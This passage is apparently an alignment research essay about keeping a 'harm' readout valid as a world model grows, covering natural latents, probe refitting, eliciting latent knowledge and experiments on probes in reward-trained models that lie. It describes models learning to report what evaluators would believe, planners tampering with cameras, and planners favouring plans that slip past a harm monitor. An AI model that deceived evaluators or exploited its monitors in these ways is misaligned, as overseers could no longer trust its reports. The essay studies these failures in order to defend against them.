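This matters less if the new model usually still contains the old concept. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same summaries. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give evidence in *Natural Latents* that the world favours some concepts over others: babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the possible meanings before hearing the word.

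The same paper proves exactly when a concept is certain to carry over. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ by a latent variable a, and Bob explains it by a latent variable b. Both a and b satisfy *mediation*, which means that once we know the latent variable, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. A latent variable satisfies *redundancy* if we can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Alice can be sure that a is a function of b, whatever model Bob uses, if and only if a also satisfies redundancy.

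The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of b, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. But a can be computed from either, with the same result. Two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so each value of b allows only one value of a. For the converse, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. If a must be a function of b in both cases, it must be a function of each part alone.

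Temperature comes close to meeting these conditions. De Blanc's paper opens with an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the motion of atoms, then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic. In a gas at equilibrium, either of two separated chunks reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, their detailed states are nearly independent. So if the quantum model makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains the connection between them, its variables must approximately determine the temperature. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) gives the physical reason. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty so fast that soon only a few quantities, such as total energy, are useful for prediction, even to a superintelligence.

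The theorem also has an approximate version, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with a coin whose bias is unknown, with all biases equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, where complete ignorance would be 1 bit. The approximate theorem then implies that the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

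Nearly all of this small average uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For those coins, the majority is almost equally likely to be heads or tails. Similarly, a concept could carry over to a new ontology with a small average error but be almost undetermined in borderline cases like carbon-14.

The other conditions limit the guarantee further. People usually adopt a new ontology because it predicts better, but the theorem applies only where the old and new predictions agree, so it doesn't help someone who cares about ghosts. A feeling that someone never shows fails the redundancy condition because it leaves no trace elsewhere. Many pairs of observations have no latent variable that meets both conditions. Where one exists, the theorem shows that some function recovers the old concept from the new model but doesn't identify that function,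 so we still don't know how the new model represents the concept.

*The Plan* describes the theory as unfinished. It specifies which information a good model must carry, but not how a trained network will represent it. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that the literature has too few examples worked out in detail. The measured convergence between networks described earlier doesn't fill the gap, since researchers still dispute whether networks converge on more than which inputs are close neighbours.

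A comment under *The Plan* questions whether an AI would share the concepts behind human values. Any observer has reason to use temperature, because it is a property of the gas. Love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts for humans because of how human minds work, and an AI with a different kind of mind could predict the world well without using them.

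## Applying these methods to value concepts in a growing world model

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to plan medication. For each possible plan, the system's world model predicts what will happen to the patient, and a readout scores that prediction for "a person is harmed", positive for yes and negative for no. The system discards every plan with a positive score and carries out the most useful of the rest. One member of staff is responsible for the readout. The developer fine-tunes the model, later replaces it with a larger one, and then trains that one on years of hospital records. Eventually the model can distinguish conditions that nobody on the staff can tell apart.

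The methods for testing and repairing readouts suit the first two updates reasonably well. After the third, the readout has to judge cases the staff can't label, and several readouts may fit everything the staff know but disagree about those cases.

### From one update to the next

Before the first update, the person responsible has to choose labelled cases. The most useful ones separate harm from whatever usually accompanies it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* pairs every harmful example with a harmless one that shares most of its words, such as a request about printing convincing twenty-pound notes and one about printing stage money. For the hospital, a good pair might be the same dose given to an adult and to a small child. The set should also include patients who look very ill but are recovering normally, and patients whose charts looked fine while a drug was damaging them. Staff can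 label the recovering patients at once, but the drug-damaged patients only if the damage is later discovered.

The number of labels needed depends on the model. In the same paper, probes trained to judge whether statements are true needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to their best possible error on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only about 240 on one with 72 billion. A set that was large enough for the old model may therefore be more than enough for a bigger one of the same family. The constants differ between tasks and families, so the hospital would have to estimate them on smaller models first.

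After the fine-tune, the staff member runs the frozen readout on the labelled cases and checks the AUC, the recall and the threshold. If the readout no longer works but a fresh probe does, a translation map is the natural repair. This assumes that the update was light and that the inputs used to fit the map resemble real patients. The map should go directly back to version 1, since errors can accumulate over a chain of maps.

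When a separately trained model replaces the old one, a map is likely to be less accurate. Refitting on the old labels is usually better, and they still apply because they describe patients rather than the model. Other options are reference examples, if nobody can run the old model any more, and backward-compatible training, if the hospital can influence how the developer trains the new one.

Next, the staff member checks behaviour by taking a plan that the system rejects, changing only the predicted harm in the model's internal state, and seeing whether the system now accepts it. If it doesn't, something other than harm caused the rejection.

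The hospital should decide what results it will accept before it sees them, and score the difficult cases separately. Suppose the test set has 950 patients for whom harm and the appearance of harm coincide, and 50 with silent damage. A readout that detects only the appearance gets 95% right but misses all 50. Even a perfect score on the difficult cases is limited evidence. If the readout misses none of 300, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a readout with that rate would miss none of 300 about 5% of the time. If the new version fails, the hospital can keep the old one, or use the new one only for drugs and patients like those in the test.

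| Method | What it needs | What it preserves or shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation map | Both versions' outputs on the same unlabelled inputs | The old scores, including mistakes | Distinctions that the old model lacked |
| Backward-compatible training | Control over the new model's training | Use of old readouts and stored data | Inputs unlike the training data |
| Reference examples | Two models that arrange inputs similarly | Similarities to the examples | Whether a given readout will transfer |
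| Refitting on labels | Cases that people can judge | Agreement with those judgements | Cases where several fitting readouts disagree |
| Refitting on the readout's own outputs | A clear gap between the classes | Continuity between versions | Slow movement away from the concept |
| Following features | A dictionary that covers both versions | Which features split, merged or faded | Which new feature the concept should follow |
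| Intervening on the concept | Access to the model's internal state | Whether behaviour depends on the concept | Behaviour in untested situations |

### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose that after the third update the model has two features. One, *u*, is 1 if the person is harmed and −1 if not. The other, *v*, is 1 if the person appears harmed to the staff and in the records, and −1 if not. In every case labelled so far, *u* and *v* are equal. The staff member now has to fit a map from the two features to the old score, which was 1 for harm and −1 for no harm.

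| Case | u | v | Map u | Map v | Map (u + v)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose with visible symptoms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal dose, patient well | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| New case: drug silently damages the liver | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

All three maps fit the known cases with zero error. In the new case, the first rejects the plan, the second allows it, and the third gives a score exactly on the threshold.

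As with the surgeon's request, more data of the old kind can't distinguish between them. For a map αu + βv, every labelled case gives the same equation, α + β = 1, which has infinitely many solutions.

A fitting program will still return one of these solutions, for reasons unrelated to harm. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, and with a slight penalty it would give roughly α = β = ½. But suppose the model stores the second feature at three times the size, as 3v. The smallest weights that fit are then 0.1 on u and 0.3 on 3v, which makes the readout 0.1u + 0.9v. This readout scores the liver case at −0.8 and allows the plan. Whether silent damage counts as harm has therefore depended on the scale of the model's axes, which training doesn't fix.

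Adding a patient who looks terrible after successful surgery can help. This patient has u = −1 and v = 1, and the staff would label them −1, which gives the equation −α + β = −1. Combined with the earlier equation, this leaves only α = 1 and β = 0, the map we want. But this works only because the map is linear in u and v. A more flexible readout could learn "harmed and appears harmed", which fits all the labels, including this one, and still allows the plan that damages the liver.

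Labelled cases of silent damage would rule out that readout too, if the labels are right. If staff label the liver case from the chart, they will write −1, and *v* will be the only linear map that fits. Follow-up studies and autopsies would correct some of these labels. But they reveal only damage that somebody eventually discovers, so "harm that somebody will discover" would still fit every label as well as "harm" does.

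### The same ambiguity in a language model

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) created this situation in real networks. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The true bit and the required answer are therefore always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either one.

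Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals in every test. At the last layer, a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It ranked them almost perfectly backwards, as it would if it had learned to detect the required answer instead of the true one. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the activations still encoded the true bit. Those probes also had about twice as many training examples, but adding more conversations with allies would not have separated the true bit from the required answer.

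The labels alone did not determine which property the probe followed. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Probes trained on their conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth when tested on rivals.

The experiment also shows that refitting a probe can make it less accurate on cases missing from the refitting data. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. A probe trained under a fifteenth prompt and then frozen had an AUC between 0.875 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals under all 14. Probes refitted for each prompt, using only conversations with allies, had AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the same test. Under one prompt, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, even though both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly.

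A refit can therefore change what a readout means without changing its score on the labelled cases. To check for this, the hospital could run both a mapped and a refitted readout on new, unlabelled cases and have specialists investigate any cases where the two disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both readouts might be tracking *v*.

The game is much simpler than judging harm. The secret bit appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it rather than anything the model worked out.

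### Reporting what the model knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known account of this problem. Its example is the vault discussed earlier, in which a model predicts what the cameras will show and a planner searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the model must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video. The problem is to train a *reporter*, a readout that answers questions about what the model represents.

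Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters. The *direct translator* converts the model's picture of the situation into human terms. If the model tracks what is at each position in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The *human simulator* uses only the video and the planned actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. In the hospital, the direct translator corresponds to *u* and the human simulator to *v*. The two reporters give identical answers on training questions that people answer correctly. If people make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

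In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families and describes a possible network that would defeat each one. Some proposals penalised the reporter for using many of the model's activations, in the hope that the truth could be read from a few. But in some situations, determining what a person will believe takes fewer activations than determining what is true. Others rewarded reporters whose answers change when hidden facts change. A reporter could satisfy this by using the model's state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. These counterexamples show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often such networks would arise in practice.

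Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent honest if it reports what it considers most probable, and they compare honest agents with *evaluation simulators*, which report what their evaluator would consider most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

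The second result assumes that training has no bias towards any particular agent among those that perform optimally on the training data. Real training does have biases, for example towards simpler functions, and these might favour honesty or work against it. The theorem also covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that inspect the network. It understates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables and so doesn't cover redrawn categories.

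### Experiments on telling truth from belief

In practice, probes are often closer to the direct translator than these arguments suggest. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In one dataset, the model accepts a sum for Bob if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's answer coincide, and tested them on hard questions with Bob, where the two can differ.

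A probe that followed Bob's errors would have had an average AUC of 0.53 for predicting the truth, while a probe trained on correct labels for hard questions had 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, which puts its AUC at about 0.79. This is far better than following Bob, but too low to rely on for medication.

Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, but those on later layers were less predictable. In Jayabahu's game, too, probes trained on conversations with allies ranked the rivals' cases correctly at some earlier layers and backwards at later ones. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer at which the probe achieves 95% of its best above-chance AUC on the training distribution. The hospital could apply this rule because it requires no labels from the difficult cases.

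Some evidence also suggests that models represent truth and common belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people of a past era believed with statements that were also false by that era's standards. The direction separating the two groups is nearly orthogonal to the truth direction. If a model represents harm and apparent harm this distinctly, a readout could in principle track either one.

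But *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes detect the model's own judgement, which can be wrong. Even a perfect direct translator would report only what the model judges to be harm, so it would miss liver damage that the model failed to predict.

Another approach is to tell the model how good its evaluator is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to check one-digit sums but often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a level that never occurred in training. The model accepted 22% of wrong answers on average, compared with 48% after training without these descriptions. Six of the nine runs improved greatly and three did not.

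In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant and then asked it for unbiased ones. Its answers were even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% when it was trained without the labels. The original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, scored 82%, so the labels prevented only part of the drop. For harm, a similar method would need evaluators of visibly different quality, such as students, nurses and specialists, and the model would have to extrapolate correctly to an evaluator better than all of them.

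### Whether larger models make this easier

Freshly trained probes generally improve as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* measures the error as 1 − AUC, with up to a million labels per model. For judging whether statements are true, the error in the Qwen2.5 family fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, close to the curve

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size lowers the error by about 14%, so halving it takes a model about 23 times as large. The same form of curve fits the other five tasks, including harmful requests and attempts to disguise them.

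Other measurements show smaller gains from model size. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the average AUC rose from 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters to 0.913 on one with 27 billion and 0.916 on one with 70 billion. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested probes on a task that required linking names to the right items, and found similar accuracy in all the tested models with at least a billion parameters.

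All of these probes had labels for the distinction they were tested on. The error in the scaling law would be just as low if *u* and *v* coincided in all the training and test data and the probe had learned *v*. It matters more to the hospital whether probes on larger models are more likely to learn the intended property when the labels fit more than one.

Work on truth probes suggests that they are. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. As in Laubrock's tests, negation separates truth from whether the two things a statement names belong together. The probes did no better than chance on any of six topics with Llama-2-7B, but they beat chance on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the chat version of the 70B model. A probe can beat chance and still make many errors,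 and the Llama 3.1 models differ from Llama 2 in training as well as size. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) also reports that truth probes generalise better to other datasets in larger models.

However, a larger model does not guarantee that a probe will stay valid. Qwen2.5-14B was larger than the Gemma model in Jayabahu's game, but after reward training its probe ranked the rivals' cases almost as completely backwards as Gemma's did, with an AUC of 0.023. The studies of negation also concern facts that people can check. A larger world model might represent both harm and "what the staff will notice" more cleanly, so a readout could pick up either one.

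### When a planner searches for low scores

Rare errors are much more common among the plans a planner carries out than among the cases a monitor checks, because the planner searches for plans that score well, while the monitor takes cases as they come. Suppose that 1% of the plans that pass the hospital's readout cause silent harm. Suppose also that usefulness is normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless plans, but that the harmful ones average one standard deviation higher, perhaps because they skip slow precautions. The system carries out the most useful plan it finds.

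| Plans that pass the readout | Chance that the chosen plan causes silent harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | about 15% |
| 1,000,000 | about 48% |

The readout has the same error rate in every row, but a better planner finds more of the extreme cases, which are disproportionately harmful. If silent harm made plans no more useful, the chance would stay at 1% however many plans the system considered. So the hospital should test the readout both on plans the new system actually chooses and on a random sample. Training the model against the readout adds a different pressure, because it can change the representation itself.

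The vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is a thought experiment that combines a planner, a learned world model and a readout of human approval. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) comes closer to a test. It measures how well detectors can tell real positive measurements from faked ones in a version of the diamond problem. Encouragingly, detectors performed similarly on types of action absent from training. But those actions come from templates, and a planner that searches for weaknesses in the detector would be a harder test.

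Mallen and colleagues, Jayabahu and the scaling studies all used language models on fixed sets of questions or prompts. None tested an agent that plans with a growing world model. Researchers could do so in a simulated hospital where they know which patients are really harmed but the agent's sensors show only how patients appear. They would train a harm readout on cases where appearance matches actual harm, let the world model learn from more data, and compare frozen, mapped and refitted readouts on cases where the two differ. Then they would let the agent plan against each readout and count the patients harmed. Two more runs, one pairing the old planner with the larger world model and the other pairing a stronger planner with the old world model, would show whether any extra harm came from the changed representation or the stronger search.
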